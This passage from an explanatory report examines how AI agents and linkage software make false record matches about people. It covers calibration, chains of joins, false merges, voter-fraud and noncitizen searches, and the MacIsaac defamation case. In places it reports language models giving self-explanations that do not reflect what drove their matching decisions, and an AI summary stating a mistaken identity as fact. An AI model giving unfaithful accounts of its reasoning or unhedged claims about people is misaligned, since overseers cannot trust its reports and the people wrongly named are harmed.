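EnsembleLink would link about 189 of the 200 dead claimants correctly and mark 637 living ones as dead. The cutoffs contribute more to such errors than the language models do, since one of the two programs that use language models comes first in the table and the other third. Dasanaike chose most of the cutoffs to give the best F1 score on data where four in five voters had a match, and they are far too lenient for a file where one in fifty does. The programs also had only names and birth years. A full birth date and a stricter cutoff would improve all four, but someone has to realize that the cutoff needs to change.

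Matching also gets harder as the number of candidates grows. Lermen and colleagues tested another system that matched 987 LinkedIn profiles to Hacker News accounts, again with a true match for each. As the pool of accounts grew from 1,000 to about 89,000, they kept precision at 90% by making the system abstain more often, and the share of people it identified fell from 68.3% to 55.2%. With embedding similarity alone, the share fell from 47.6% to 26.6%. Similarly, if the benefits office tightens its rule to keep precision up as its register grows, it misses more deaths.

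### Whether 90% means 90%

If a system is well calibrated, about nine in ten of the pairs it rates 90% likely to match are matches. The usual measure of calibration is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). An analyst sorts the pairs into bins by stated probability and finds the gap in each bin between the average stated probability and the actual share of matches. The ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of pairs in each bin.

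A model can have a low expected calibration error (ECE) and still be seriously overconfident about the pairs it links. Suppose it assigns a match probability of 1% to 900 pairs, of which 9 are matches, and 90% to another 100 pairs, of which 80 are matches. The gap between the assigned probability and the actual match rate is zero in the first bin and 0.10 in the second, so the ECE is 0.01. If the model links the 100 pairs in the second bin, 20% of those links are false, twice the 10% its probabilities imply.

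In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Model-Based Entity Matching*, Kamsteeg, Cardenas-Cartagena and colleagues (2025) trained RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, on labelled pairs of product listings, citations, songs and companies, then measured its expected calibration error (ECE). The model was somewhat overconfident, with an ECE ranging from about 0.004 for citations to 0.055 for companies. *Temperature scaling*, which pulls all the probabilities towards 50% by an amount chosen on separate labelled data, reduced the ECE by 8% to 24% on the public datasets.

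Those are low figures, but nearly all of the model's probabilities were close to 0 or 1, so the ECE mostly reflects easy pairs. In the worst bin for the product data, the gap between stated probability and actual share of matches averaged 0.93. Few pairs fell into such bins, so the figure is unreliable, but users most need the probability for uncertain pairs. Kamsteeg and colleagues note that a model could get a perfect ECE on a dataset where half the pairs match by answering 50% every time.

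These results don't carry over to an agent linking records about people, for two reasons. First, RoBERTa had learned from labelled pairs in the same dataset, over 67,000 of them for the companies, while an agent normally has none. Second, the right probability for a pair depends on the base rate, and between 11% and 28% of the test pairs were matches. Suppose a model has learned from the product data, where 11% of pairs are matches, and correctly gives a pair a 90% probability of being a match. If the same evidence turned up in a file where one compared pair in a thousand is a match, the correct probability would be about 7%. The model would still report 90%, because the text of the two records would be the same.

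Dasanaike tested calibration on people, using the voters who had moved. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.01 for Splink, 0.02 for fastLink and 0.07 for fuzzylink. For names across languages, fuzzylink's ECE was 0.25, because its probabilities were much too low. EnsembleLink doesn't return a probability, so it has no ECE until someone calibrates its scores. After each program was calibrated on a small labelled sample, every ECE was about 0.01 or less. This calibration takes little work and is well worth doing, but every voter in the test had a record to find. The benefits office would need its own labelled sample, with the same proportion of living claimants as its files.

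Evidence on large models is more worrying, though it concerns companies rather than people. In *Growing Clusters Lower the Bar*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2026) showed models one or more records from a French company and asked whether a new record belonged to the same company. They used official company numbers to determine the right answers. For each of 266 companies, the new record came either from that company or from a different one with a similar name.

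When the models had more records of the company to compare with, they accepted more genuine records but also more false ones. The open model Qwen2.5-32B accepted 18% of the genuine records and 4.5% of the false ones when it had one record to compare with, and 88% and 37% when it had sixteen. The share of false records accepted rose by 13.5 to 32.3 percentage points in six open models, and by 24 and 22 points in Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, which ran without extended reasoning.

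Some increase is expected, because a stranger is more likely to resemble at least one of sixteen records than a single record. In the terms of the previous section, u goes up. But the models' rate of yes answers rose much more than their ability to tell genuine records from false ones. The chance that Qwen2.5-32B scores a randomly chosen genuine record above a randomly chosen false one rose only from 72% to 80%.

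Han and colleagues also recorded the probability that the open models assigned to answering "yes". When shown sixteen records, Qwen2.5-32B gave a probability that rounds to exactly 1 for 46% of the genuine records and 12% of the false ones. There were twice as many false records as genuine ones, so about a third of the answers with that probability were wrong. The test was deliberately hard, and some of the false records had exactly the same name as a genuine one. Two of the six models, OLMo-2 and Mistral, almost never went above 99% for a false record. The increase in false matches also didn't appear for Czech and Bulgarian companies, where a single record with a full address was enough to identify the company. Records about people with common names are probably closer to the French case.

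General tests of model confidence had similar results. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found that models are on average more confident than they are accurate. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 leading models to state their confidence and found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Neither study tested record matching, and no study in this section measured how well a large model's stated confidence matches its accuracy on pairs of personal records.

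A confidence score can still be useful for ranking links. Lermen and colleagues found that embedding similarity ranked them poorly, because very similar pairs were not reliably correct. With a cutoff set for 99% precision, the similarity method identified 4.4% of the people in the LinkedIn test, while a model that compared the candidates and gave a confidence score identified 45.1%. An office could sensibly review an agent's links starting with the least confident, even if it doesn't trust the percentages.

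### The reasons a model gives

An agent can also explain a link in words. For the living claimant, it might write, "Same name and date of birth; the address differs because she moved." This sounds like a record of how the agent reached its decision, and a busy official may accept it as one.

Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026), in *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, tested how three large language models explain their own matching decisions on ten datasets. Along with each decision, they asked for two kinds of explanation, a score for how much each field or word had contributed and a change to the records that would reverse the answer. For instance, a model that had judged a Nikon D850 and a Nikon D750 to be different cameras might propose changing "D850" to "D750".

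Both kinds of explanation can be checked. If a field mattered, hiding it should make the model's decisions worse. If a proposed change would reverse the answer, the model should give the opposite answer once the change is made. The researchers found that the explanations often failed these checks and did not reflect what had driven the decision. The explanations also varied with the wording of the request, and the two kinds often disagreed with each other. When asked how they had arrived at their scores, the models gave largely inconsistent answers.

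Methods that ignore the model's explanation and instead alter the records many times to see when the answer changes were much more reliable. However, each alteration requires another call to the model. Teofili and colleagues propose using the model's explanation to decide which alterations to try first, which reduces the number of calls by up to a factor of ten.

An official can do a simple version by hand. If the agent says it considered the claimant's different address, the official can replace that address with one on the other side of the country and run the comparison again. If the agent is just as confident as before, the address probably had little effect on its decision. But even an accurate explanation only describes why the agent made the link, and the link can still be false. In this case the claimant's name and birth date do match the dead woman's, but the records belong to two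 different people.

### What a sample of 100 can show

People often judge these systems by checking a sample of their links. Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski did this in *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (2026) for GPTKB 2.0, a database of 1.6 million people, places and other things that they generated entirely from OpenAI models. Each time a model mentioned a name, the system decided whether the name referred to an existing entry. It retrieved the five entries with the most similar names, and a model chose one of them, "None of the above" or "Unsure". The last two options are a simple protection against forced links, and an agent's instructions can include them too.

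The researchers checked 100 cases in which the system had merged a mention into an existing entry with the same name, and 98 were correct. Of 100 merges between different names, 91 were correct. They also checked 100 pairs of entries that the system had kept separate despite a shared name, and all 100 were correct. The database has 309 different entries called "Faculty of Law".

Chance alone could shift each of these numbers. Researchers usually express this uncertainty with a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value 95% of the time.

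| Correct in the sample | 95% confidence interval for the true share |
|---|---|
| 98 of 100 | 93% to 99.8% |
| 91 of 100 | 84% to 96% |

A sample of 100 is enough to show that merges of records with different names are less than 99% accurate, and that merges of records with identical names are more than 90% accurate. It is too small to distinguish an error rate of 1% from one of 5%. Over a million merges, an accuracy interval of 93% to 99.8% corresponds to between about 2,000 and 70,000 false merges.

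If a check of n cases finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as approximately 3 divided by n, which is known as the *rule of three*. For the 100 pairs that the system kept apart, that is 3%. To show that fewer than one link in a thousand is false, someone would have to check about 3,000 links and find no errors.

The sample also has to resemble the cases that matter. Hu and colleagues sampled merges from all the facts in the database, so entries that appear very often, such as the United States with its 128 alternative names, were much more likely to be selected than the 56% of entries that appear only once. Benefit claimants are more like the rare entries. Missed links are even harder to sample. For each of 100 entries, the researchers looked for duplicates among the 20 entries with the most similar names, and found none for 95. This search would have missed duplicates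 with completely different names.

Some of the earlier figures are also based on small counts. Fuzzylink linked 4 of the 400 voters who had no match, or 1.0%. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3% to 2.5%, so fuzzylink's precision in the death check could be from 43% to 88%.

The problem is worst when matches are rare. Lermen and colleagues report that their system could identify at least 9% of the people who had a match, with 90% precision, even if only one search in 10,000 had a match. They calculated this from a test on Reddit users that included about 5,000 people with no match. In a million searches at that base rate, 100 people would have a match and the system would identify 9 of them, so 90% precision allows only one false identification among the other 999,900. A test with 5,000 unmatched people can't measure a rate that low. The result must come from a cutoff at which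 the system made no false identifications in the test. By the rule of three, the true rate could be 0.06%, or about 600 false identifications in the million searches. Precision would then be about 1.5%.

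## How a chain of joins builds a false profile

The death check needs only one link per claimant, but many questions about a person need several. An agent often finds each record by using details from the previous one.

Suppose the benefits office asks its agent whether a claimant has income she hasn't declared. The agent starts with her name and birth date and works through five databases:

1. An address register lists a woman with that name and birth date, and gives her address.
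2. A payroll file lists a woman with that name at that address, and gives her employer.
3. A court database holds a judgment against a woman with that name who works for that employer. The judgment mentions that she is a licensed electrician.
4. A licensing board lists an electrician with that name in the same town, and gives her licence number and business address.
5. A company register lists a business at that address with an owner of the same name.

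The agent reports with 98% confidence that the claimant owns a business. But 98% is the probability for the last join only, that the business owner and the electrician are the same woman. Whether the business owner is the claimant depends on all five joins.

### Multiplying the joins

If each join is right 98% of the time and the joins are independent, every join in a chain of five is right about 90% of the time (0.98⁵). For a chain of ten, this falls to about 82%.

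| Precision of each join | All five right | All ten right |
|---|---|---|
| 99.8% | 99% | 98% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% |
| 98% | 90% | 82% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% |

To be 98% sure of a profile built from ten joins, the office needs each join to be right 99.8% of the time. If it runs the five-join check on all 10,000 claimants and each join is right 98% of the time, about 960 profiles will contain at least one false link.

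*DSABench* has an example of this arithmetic, though with databases instead of people. Its search tool shortlisted ten databases for each task. For tasks that combine independent facts from several databases, the shortlists contained 83.8% of the databases needed, but only 61% of the shortlists contained every database the task needed. For tasks where the agent has to explore what is available, the figures were 76.6% and 45%. A task needs about three databases on average. If the search tool found each one independently, with a probability of 83.8% or 76.6%, it would find all three 59% or 45% of the time.

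How an agent joins records affects how much of a flawed profile is wrong. If it compares every new record with the claimant's own file, each false link adds one false fact, and the average flawed profile has about one wrong fact out of five. In a chain, everything after the first false link describes somebody else. Just as many profiles are flawed, but the average flawed one has about three wrong facts out of five.

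### When errors are not independent

The 90% figure is exact if each join has a 98% chance of being right when all the earlier joins were right. If 98% is only an average over all joins, the errors may be concentrated in the same people's profiles, and anywhere from 90% to 98% of profiles could be entirely right.

When errors are concentrated among certain people, more profiles can be entirely right overall even though most of those people's profiles contain an error. Suppose one claimant in ten has a common name, and joins are right 81% of the time for these people and 99.9% of the time for everyone else, for an average of 98%. Then 93% of all profiles are entirely right, which is more than independence predicts, but only 35% are entirely right among people with common names.

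An early mistake in a chain can also make a later one look correct. Suppose the first join links the claimant to the wrong woman in the address register, one who has the same name and birth date but lives across town. The agent then searches the payroll file for that name at the wrong woman's address, and finds her. In the English hospital data, agreement on postcode multiplied the odds of a match by about 68,000, while disagreement cut them to about a third. At those rates, the false link makes the odds that the stranger's payroll record is a match look about 200,000 times higher than they would with the claimant's real address.

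The address, payroll and court records, the licence and the business all belong to the same woman, so the four links between them are correct. But she is not the person being profiled, so the first link is wrong, and so are all five facts in the profile. An auditor who checked the later joins one at a time would find no errors.

Later evidence can also expose an error. The court judgment might give the woman's age as 61 when the claimant is 34. Suppose each record about a stranger has a 40% chance of visibly contradicting the claimant's own file. If the first join is a false link, four more records follow, and there is an 87% chance that at least one of them reveals the mistake. No later record can reveal a false link at the fifth join, because it is the last. Over the whole chain, later records would cut the share of profiles with an unnoticed false link from 9.6% to 4.3%.

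This works only if the agent goes back to the original file each time and changes its plan when something doesn't fit. Some evidence suggests that agents are bad at changing their plans. hamel.dev's *Evals for Data Agents* summarizes a talk by Shreya Shankar, who helped build a benchmark for agents that query databases. Agents often wrote a plan first and stuck to it after the data contradicted it.

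### How two people become one

If records A and B describe the same person, and so do B and C, then A and C must too. Many systems rely on this to merge all records connected by a chain of links. The reasoning holds for true matches but can fail for links, because some links are false.

Suppose record A is for Juan Garcia of Oak Street, born in 1950, and record C is for his daughter Julia Garcia, also of Oak Street, born in 1982. A reasonable matching system would not link A and C directly. Record B contains only "J. Garcia, Oak Street". It fits both A and C, so a system that scores each pair separately might give each link a 90% probability, though at most one can be correct. If the system accepts both links, it merges father and daughter into one profile with two birth years and any debts, convictions and illnesses that either of them had.

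One false link can create many more when a system merges all connected records. Suppose the father and the daughter have five records each, and the system has correctly linked every pair within each group, for a total of 20 links. It then makes one false link between the groups. Its precision is still 95%, because 20 of its 21 links are correct. But if it merges all the connected records, it in effect links all 25 pairs of his records and hers, and precision drops to 44%.

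False merges also become more likely as files grow. If each pairing of one person's record with another person's has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false link, two people with five records each have a 2.5% chance of being merged. With 20 records each, the chance is 33%. In a related problem, the models that Han and colleagues tested on French companies accepted more wrong records as the number of records already on file increased.

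Simplified names can act as the vague record in the middle of a chain. One company interviewed for *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* said an analyst would match its customers to its sales accounts by removing endings such as "Inc" and "Corp", putting the names in lower case, and joining on what is left. This is a reasonable way to find a customer whose name appears in two forms, but it also links any two firms whose names differ only in the ending.

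A system can guard against this by comparing every pair of records in a group before merging them, and refusing to merge if any two clearly conflict. Juan's and Julia's records would then stay separate. But the system will also miss some correct links, for instance when a woman has changed both her surname and her address and only a record from the year of her wedding connects her old records to her new ones.

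Keeping the original records and the list of links between them also helps. If the system has overwritten ten records with one merged profile, nobody can easily tell later which debts were the father's.

### One source counted several times

An agent will often look for confirmation of an uncertain fact. This is good practice if the sources are independent, but many copy from each other.

Suppose a web page describes the claimant as the owner of a business, and the agent is ten times as likely to find such a page if she owns one as if she doesn't. If one claimant in a hundred owns a business, the page raises the odds that she does from about 1:100 to about 1:10, a probability of 9%. The agent then finds two more pages that agree. If all three are independent, the likelihood ratios multiply to 1,000 and the probability rises to 91%. If the other two pages copied the first, the probability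 is still 9%.

The false death records described earlier could easily mislead an agent in this way. One technician's typing error spreads from the death file to a bank and a tax office, and an agent that checks all three finds that each lists a living woman as dead.

Removing exact duplicates solves only part of this problem. *MIMEO* (Kassis, 2026) describes an open-source tool that collects a well-known expert's public work and turns it into a file for agents to use. The tool ranks ideas by how many of the collected records support them. It drops repeated web addresses, but it can still count a syndicated article, a mirror site or two write-ups of the same talk as separate records. Kassis therefore treats the count as useful for ranking but not as proof that independent sources agree.

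Checking the agent's citations doesn't reveal a false link either. The mimeo tool compares each quotation with the saved text of its source and discards any that it can't find there. In eight logged runs, it discarded 41 of 311 quotations. In a separate test with the check switched off, two of 36 quotations were invented sentences attributed to living people. With the check on, none of 34 were invented, although one was credited to the wrong source. The check is useful, but as Kassis points out, finding the words in a record does not show that the record belongs to the right person. In the benefits office example, the judgment that the agent cites exists and the agent reports it accurately, but it is against another woman.

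### A guess saved as a fact

Agents rarely keep everything they have read in context. They write results to tables, summarize them, and save notes for later sessions. Any of these steps can omit the fact that a link between records was uncertain.

Say an agent decides in March that there is an 80% chance the claimant works for a plumbing firm. It writes the firm's name in the "employer" column of a table that has no column for the probability. In June, another agent uses that employer to find a court record, which has a 95% chance of being the claimant's if the employer is right. The second agent reports 95%, but the chance that both links are right is 76%.

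The second agent cannot correct for this, because the entry looks the same as one copied from the claimant's own tax return. A link made at 51% also looks the same as one made at 99.9%.

The obvious remedy is to store each link with its probability, the records that support it and the other candidates. *Learned Enterprise Data Comprehension* (Torres and Mills, 2026) describes a system that does something similar for columns and tables. The system has to work out, for example, that "buyer_id" in one database and "customer_id" in another both identify customers. It keeps a score for every possible label rather than a single label for each column, along with the evidence for and against, so an agent using it can see when the runner-up scored almost as high as the top label.

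The system did very well on a benchmark, but the comparison removed the entire learned layer at once, so it can't show how much the graded scores contributed. The scores also apply to types of data, not to individual people, so the agent still has to match a particular customer's records.

### What the benchmarks measure

No available benchmark counts the false links an agent makes across a chain of joins about real people, though a few test parts of this task.

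The test closest to the benefits office case is probably the Data Agent Benchmark, which *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* introduced in 2026. Its 104 questions cover 17 collections of data, and each question requires at least two databases. In 76 of the questions, the fields that connect the databases do not match. GPT-5.5 answered 57% correctly, Gemini 3.1 Pro 52% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 48%, averaged over five attempts at each question. These were leading models at the time of testing but no longer are.

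The published analysis doesn't show how much of the 43% failure rate came from bad joins. GPT-5 sorted 196 failed attempts by cause and put 57% of them under "incorrect implementation". That category includes faulty joins, arithmetic mistakes and badly written text searches, with no separate count for each. Another 31% had the wrong plan and 11% used the wrong data. These shares are rough. A person who checked 30 of the labels fully agreed with 20, and when GPT-5.4 did the sorting, it put 44% under implementation and 42% under planning.

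Two of the data collections are more informative about linkage. One covers US government contracts. Its builders damaged the contract numbers separately in each table, swapping characters that look alike, such as 0 and O, and adding irrelevant prefixes. When the agents were given a note about the damage, they worked hard to repair it. Without the note, according to the paper, they never discovered the problem and returned wrong answers. But only GPT-5.5 scored lower without the note, falling from 50% to 38%. Claude rose from 34% to 40% and Gemini from 40% to 42%, so knowing about the damage led those two to put in more effort but not to give better answers.

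The other collection holds song records, and the agent must work out which of them describe the same song. With notes on the data, GPT-5.5 scored 67%, Gemini 73% and Claude 13%. Without the notes, the scores fell to 27%, 27% and 0%. These results come from only three questions and 15 attempts per model, but they suggest that agents often fail to consider that two differing records might describe the same thing unless someone tells them.

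The benchmark also accepts any response that contains the complete correct answer, even if false links have added wrong items. An agent asked for a list of people could include several who don't belong on it and still pass.

Newer systems score far higher on an earlier, 54-question version of this benchmark. Torres and Mills report 94.67% for their system and 84.13% for the same Claude Opus 5 agent without the learned layer. The benchmark's own agent, built on Claude Opus 4.6, scored 55.51%. The 57% is therefore a poor guide to what current agents can do. However, only 26 of those 54 questions have mismatched join fields, compared with all 50 questions in the current version's other collections, including those on government contracts.

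*DSABench* also tests whether agents can work out how the databases they find depend on each other, and whether they can run the queries. The best score was 60.55% for naming exactly the right databases, 34.66% for also getting the structure right, and 16.99% for completing the whole task when the agent could ask the user one question. These scores come from different set-ups, so they don't show how one agent did at each step. In a single set-up with four models, the agents got the structure right in 55% to 58% of the tasks where they had named the right databases, and ran the queries correctly in 32% to 37% of those. They therefore completed about one in five of the tasks where they had named the right databases. These failures have little to do with identity, because only 22 of the 815 tasks involve feeding one query's result into the next, and the agents pass values such as a film title,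 which they don't have to match to a person.

### Asking before guessing

When a name fits several people, the simplest solution is often to ask the user which one they mean. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (Tao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) introduces DiscoBench, a benchmark that tests whether web search agents do this. It has 211 questions, mostly in Chinese, that each take several steps to answer. The researchers made 463 of these steps ambiguous. In 176 of the ambiguous steps, the description fits more than one person or thing. The agent can search, answer, or ask a simulated user, who has a clue that resolves the ambiguity.

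The best of 11 models, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, answered 43.1% of the questions correctly. The models asked an average of between 0.07 and 0.84 clarifying questions per task, although the average task had more than two ambiguous steps. Most of the difficulty came from the ambiguity. When the researchers removed it, Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy rose from 40.8% to 81.0%, and the other four models they retested improved by 27 to 39 percentage points.

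The results also show that errors build up along a chain. Claude Opus 4.7 completed 57.0% of the individual steps but answered only 39.8% of the questions.

Tao and colleagues then compared what agents did at 146 of the ambiguous steps:

| What the agent did | Steps passed |
|---|---|
| Searched, then asked the user | 93.4% |
| Guessed directly | 56.5% |
| Searched repeatedly, then guessed | 51.9% |

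More searching without asking did not help. The researchers suggest that agents that keep searching have often already found several candidates but don't ask the user which is right. The gap may overstate the benefit of asking, because the agents chose when to ask and may have picked steps that were easier to settle. The simulated user also always knew the answer, whereas a benefits official may know no more than the agent and have to ask the claimant.

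Agents noticed factual mistakes in a question more easily than they noticed that the question fitted several people. This makes sense, since a factual mistake conflicts with what the agent finds, while a record about the wrong Maria Garcia may conflict with nothing. Telling the models to watch for ambiguity raised average accuracy across ten models from 28.6% to 33.7%, though Claude Opus 4.7 did slightly worse. *DSABench* found a larger benefit on a narrower measure. On its 105 ambiguous tasks, the agent identified the right databases about 40 percentage points more often when it was allowed to ask one question.

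A developer can also build the question of which person is meant into the software, so that asking it doesn't depend on the model's judgment at each step. Before collecting anything, the mimeo tool runs one web search and has a model decide whether the name could refer to several notable people, such as an economist and a basketball coach. If so, the user has to pick one. If no user is present, the program stops and prints the option to set before running it again.

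Stopping is a sensible default, and the benefits office could adopt it. The office would need a different test, because few claimants are notable and a web search won't show how many people share their names. Counting the people in the address register with the same name and birth date would be more useful. The office would also need to repeat the check at later joins. mimeo makes its choice once and stores it for later runs, so a wrong choice would carry over.

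### The MacIsaac case

According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1316*, an AI-generated summary in Google's search results reportedly stated, falsely, that Ashley MacIsaac, a fiddler from Cape Breton in Canada, had convictions for sexual offences. The error apparently came from a mix-up of identities. In December 2025, a venue reportedly relied on the summary and cancelled his concert. MacIsaac said he feared for his safety, and Google later amended the results.

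The system was a search summary, not an agent working through a chain of databases. The database describes the cause only as apparent mistaken identity, so it is unclear where the convictions came from or how they became attached to his name. If a false link caused the error, one link was enough. The summary also stated an uncertain association as fact, so the venue's staff had little reason to doubt it.

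MacIsaac sued Google for $1.5 million in the Ontario Superior Court of Justice in February 2026 (Powless, 2026, *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit*). His statement of claim alleged that the summary also wrongly described him as being on the national sex offender registry (The Canadian Press, 2026, *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac ends Google defamation lawsuit*). He ended the suit with a notice of discontinuance on July 29, 2026, so the court did not rule on his allegations about what the summary contained or on whether Google was liable.

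## Why searches for suspicious cases turn up linkage errors

When an agent builds a profile of one person, a contradiction between two records is a sign that one of them may belong to somebody else. But auditors often search for contradictions. To find claimants who are dead, people who voted twice or employees with two full-time jobs, they link records and list everyone whose records conflict. False links are overrepresented on such a list because records of two different people conflict far more often than two records of one person.

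### Sixty flags, fifty of them wrong

Suppose a benefits office pays 10,000 people who say they have no job. An agent links each of them to an entry in a tax register that covers every adult, and 99% of the links are correct. The agent then flags every claimant whose linked entry shows a full-time job.

Among the 9,900 correct links, 1 in 1,000 shows a job that the claimant has hidden, which gives about 10 flags. The 100 false links lead to strangers' tax entries, and about half of those strangers have full-time jobs, which gives another 50 flags. So the office receives about 60 names, and about 50 of them (83%) are there because of someone else's job, even though 99% of the links are right. An auditor who checked 100 links at random would probably find about one error and might well conclude that the list was reliable.

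In general, if *p* is the precision of the links, *a* the share of correct links with a real contradiction, and *b* the share of false links with an apparent one:

share of flags that are wrong = (1 − p)b ÷ [(1 − p)b + pa]

Here are some other values for the same 10,000 links, with *b* still at one half:

| Precision of the links | Claimants who hide a job | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are wrong |
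|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 5 | 33% |
| 99% | 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 50 | 83% |
| 95% | 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 250 | 96% |
| 99% | 1 in 100 | 99 | 50 | 34% |
| 99% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 50 | 98% |

Better linkage makes the flags much more reliable. But flags become less reliable as cheating gets rarer, so among offices that link records equally well, the one with the lowest rate of cheating will get the highest proportion of its accusations wrong.

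The death check is simpler because its register lists only dead people. Every link is therefore a contradiction, so the share of flags that are wrong equals the share of links that are false.

### Counting double votes

The same problem arises in searches for people who voted twice in a US election. The only details that public voter files give consistently across states are first name, last name and date of birth. About three million pairs of vote records from 2012 match on all three. Goel, Meredith and colleagues (2020) estimated in *One Person, One Vote* how many of these pairs were one person voting twice.

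The researchers began by removing records that were likely to create false pairs. An implausibly high 14% of the records had a birthday on the first of the month, which officials sometimes enter when they don't know the real date. In seven states, many pairs of voters seemed to share a name, birth date and address, and the researchers suspected that these were often fathers and sons with a wrong birth date on file. Removing these records left 104 million votes, including 763,133 pairs that matched on name and birth date.

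The next step was to calculate how many pairs would agree by chance. Suppose 200 voters born in 1970 are all called Robert Miller. They form 19,900 pairs. If birthdays are spread evenly over the year, 1 pair in 365 shares a birthday, or about 54.5 pairs. If the file contains 57 such pairs, the estimate is 2.5 double votes. In symbols:

double votes = (m − Nq) ÷ (1 − q)

Here *m* is the number of pairs that share a full birth date, *N* is the total number of pairs with that name and birth year, and *q* is the chance that two different people among them share a birthday. Dividing by 1 − *q* makes a small correction because *N* includes the double votes themselves. The estimate for a single name is mostly noise, but much of the noise cancels when the estimates for every name and birth year are added.

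Birthdays are not spread evenly, so *q* is larger than 1 in 365. More babies are born on weekdays than at weekends, and voters named June tend to have birthdays in June. Goel and colleagues included these patterns in the model, which lowered the estimate by about a quarter.

The result was 21,724 double votes, about 3% of the pairs. The other 97% were pairs of different people. Scaling this up to all 129 million voters gives about 33,000 double votes, or one for every 4,000 voters.

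The estimate is a small difference between two large numbers, 763,000 pairs observed and about 741,000 expected. If the expected number were 3% higher, the estimate of double votes would fall to zero. An earlier method by McDonald and Levitt gives about 200,000 double votes on the same data, mainly because it doesn't allow for first names going in and out of fashion.

The calculation also assumes that the file correctly records who voted. A television station reported that Charles R. Jeter Jr., a North Carolina state representative, had voted in two states in 2004. His mother had cast the South Carolina vote, and a poll manager's mistake had led her to sign next to her son's old registration. The researchers estimated that about 1.6 million voters had a second registration in another state. If clerks wrongly recorded a vote for 1.3% of those second registrations, the errors alone would produce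 about 21,000 apparent double votes, nearly all of the estimated total.

To get a rough error rate, they compared Philadelphia's 2010 poll books with its electronic records. About 1% of registrations with no vote in the poll books had one in the electronic records. If that rate held nationally, the estimate would fall to about 10,000 double votes, or one per 13,000 votes. The audit is weak evidence for the national rate because it covered only one city, and it couldn't detect mistakes in the poll books themselves, such as the one involving Jeter's mother.

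### Crosscheck

Through the Interstate Crosscheck Program, a group of states compared their voter lists. The program sent each state a list of its registrations that shared a first name, last name and birth date with a registration in another member state. In 2013 it reported 1,395,074 "potential duplicate voters" in 15 states.

Goel and colleagues obtained the list of pairs that Iowa received in 2012, which showed whether the last four digits of the two Social Security numbers in each pair matched. Both sets of digits were on file for 34,900 of the 100,140 pairs. Two strangers have a 1 in 10,000 chance of sharing these digits, so a pair with matching digits almost certainly refers to one person.

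| Iowa pairs, 2012 | Same digits (one person) | Different digits (two people) |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 25,987 | 8,913 |
| Pairs with a vote on both registrations | 7 | 1,476 |

Of all these pairs, 74% were one person registered twice, but the share was only 0.5% among pairs with two votes. This shows the selection effect in real data, since looking only at the suspicious cases raised the share of wrong matches from 26% to 99.5%. The birthday model had given 0.6% for the same group of states, close to the observed 0.5%, which is good evidence that the model works.

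Crosscheck recommended cancelling the older of two registrations if the digits agreed and the middle names were consistent. An Indiana law told local officials to cancel an Indiana registration if it was older than a registration in another state with the same name and birth date. But even when both registrations belong to one person, that person may be using the older one. Some people move away and come back, and some states record the date of the latest change instead of the original date. In the 2012 Iowa data, 2,542 people voted only on their older registration, and 7 voted on both. Cancelling the older registration would therefore have put more than 300 legitimate votes at risk for each double vote prevented. The pairs with known digits aren't a random sample, and double voting may be unusually rare among them, but Goel and colleagues point out that even with five to ten times as many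 double votes, the policy would impede many more legitimate votes than double votes.

### SAVE and the search for noncitizens

The largest current search of this kind looks for noncitizens on voter rolls using SAVE (Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements), a federal system built about 40 years ago to check whether immigrants qualify for benefits. In 2025, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) connected SAVE to Social Security records, which cover most Americans, and let states upload their entire voter rolls. According to NPR's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026), the government says the new version has checked more than 65 million voters in 26 states and flagged 28,635 as potential noncitizens, or about 1 in 2,300.

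News From The States' *After DHS flagged possible noncitizen voters* (2026) reports an examination of SAVE in which 22% of flagged people turned out to be citizens. If that share applied to all 28,635 flags, SAVE would have wrongly flagged about 6,300 citizens, or about 1 in 10,000 of the voters it checked.

Local results vary, and most are incomplete. Texas checked more than 18 million voters and flagged 2,724 as possible noncitizens. NPR's *Trump's SAVE tool is looking for noncitizen voters* reports that Denton County sent notices to 84 of them. Fourteen proved that they were citizens. Another 14 had stated on their registration forms that they were not citizens, and officials had registered them by mistake. The county cancelled the other 56 registrations because those voters had not replied with proof of citizenship, but at least one of them, Anthony Nel, has a US passport. FactCheck.org's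 *Flaws in Government Tool to ID Noncitizen Voters* reports that 11 of 97 flagged voters in Travis County already had proof of citizenship on file with the state.

Utah's search for noncitizen voters shows how far a list of suspicious cases can shrink when it is checked. A comparison with driver's licence data left 71,314 voters whose citizenship was unclear. SAVE reduced these to 8,836, and staff review reduced them to 486. In the state's final report, Lieutenant Governor Henderson (2026) gives 27 confirmed noncitizens among more than 2 million records.

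US Citizenship and Immigration Services, which runs SAVE, calls it secure and reliable. Its defenders can fairly point out that a flag is supposed to start an inquiry. ProPublica reviewed 12 of the agreements between states and DHS and found that they require officials to verify the result and then contact the voter for proof. Federal officials told a court there was "no credible evidence" of states haphazardly removing large numbers of citizens. Jane Nelson, then the Texas secretary of state, told counties to treat SAVE's strong matches as weak ones so that they would investigate for themselves. Votebeat reports that in a later letter she called SAVE "a critically important data set" but raised concerns about its accuracy. The 14 people in Denton County who had said they weren't citizens are also a real finding.

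These safeguards work only if officials follow them. ProPublica and The Texas Tribune reported that Missouri's secretary of state directed clerks to temporarily bar flagged voters before anyone had verified the flags. A federal judge blocked the new version of SAVE in June 2026, mainly on privacy grounds, and the Supreme Court allowed its use again in September. The groups challenging it told the Court that the government had still not released an error rate.

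### The wrong person or an outdated fact

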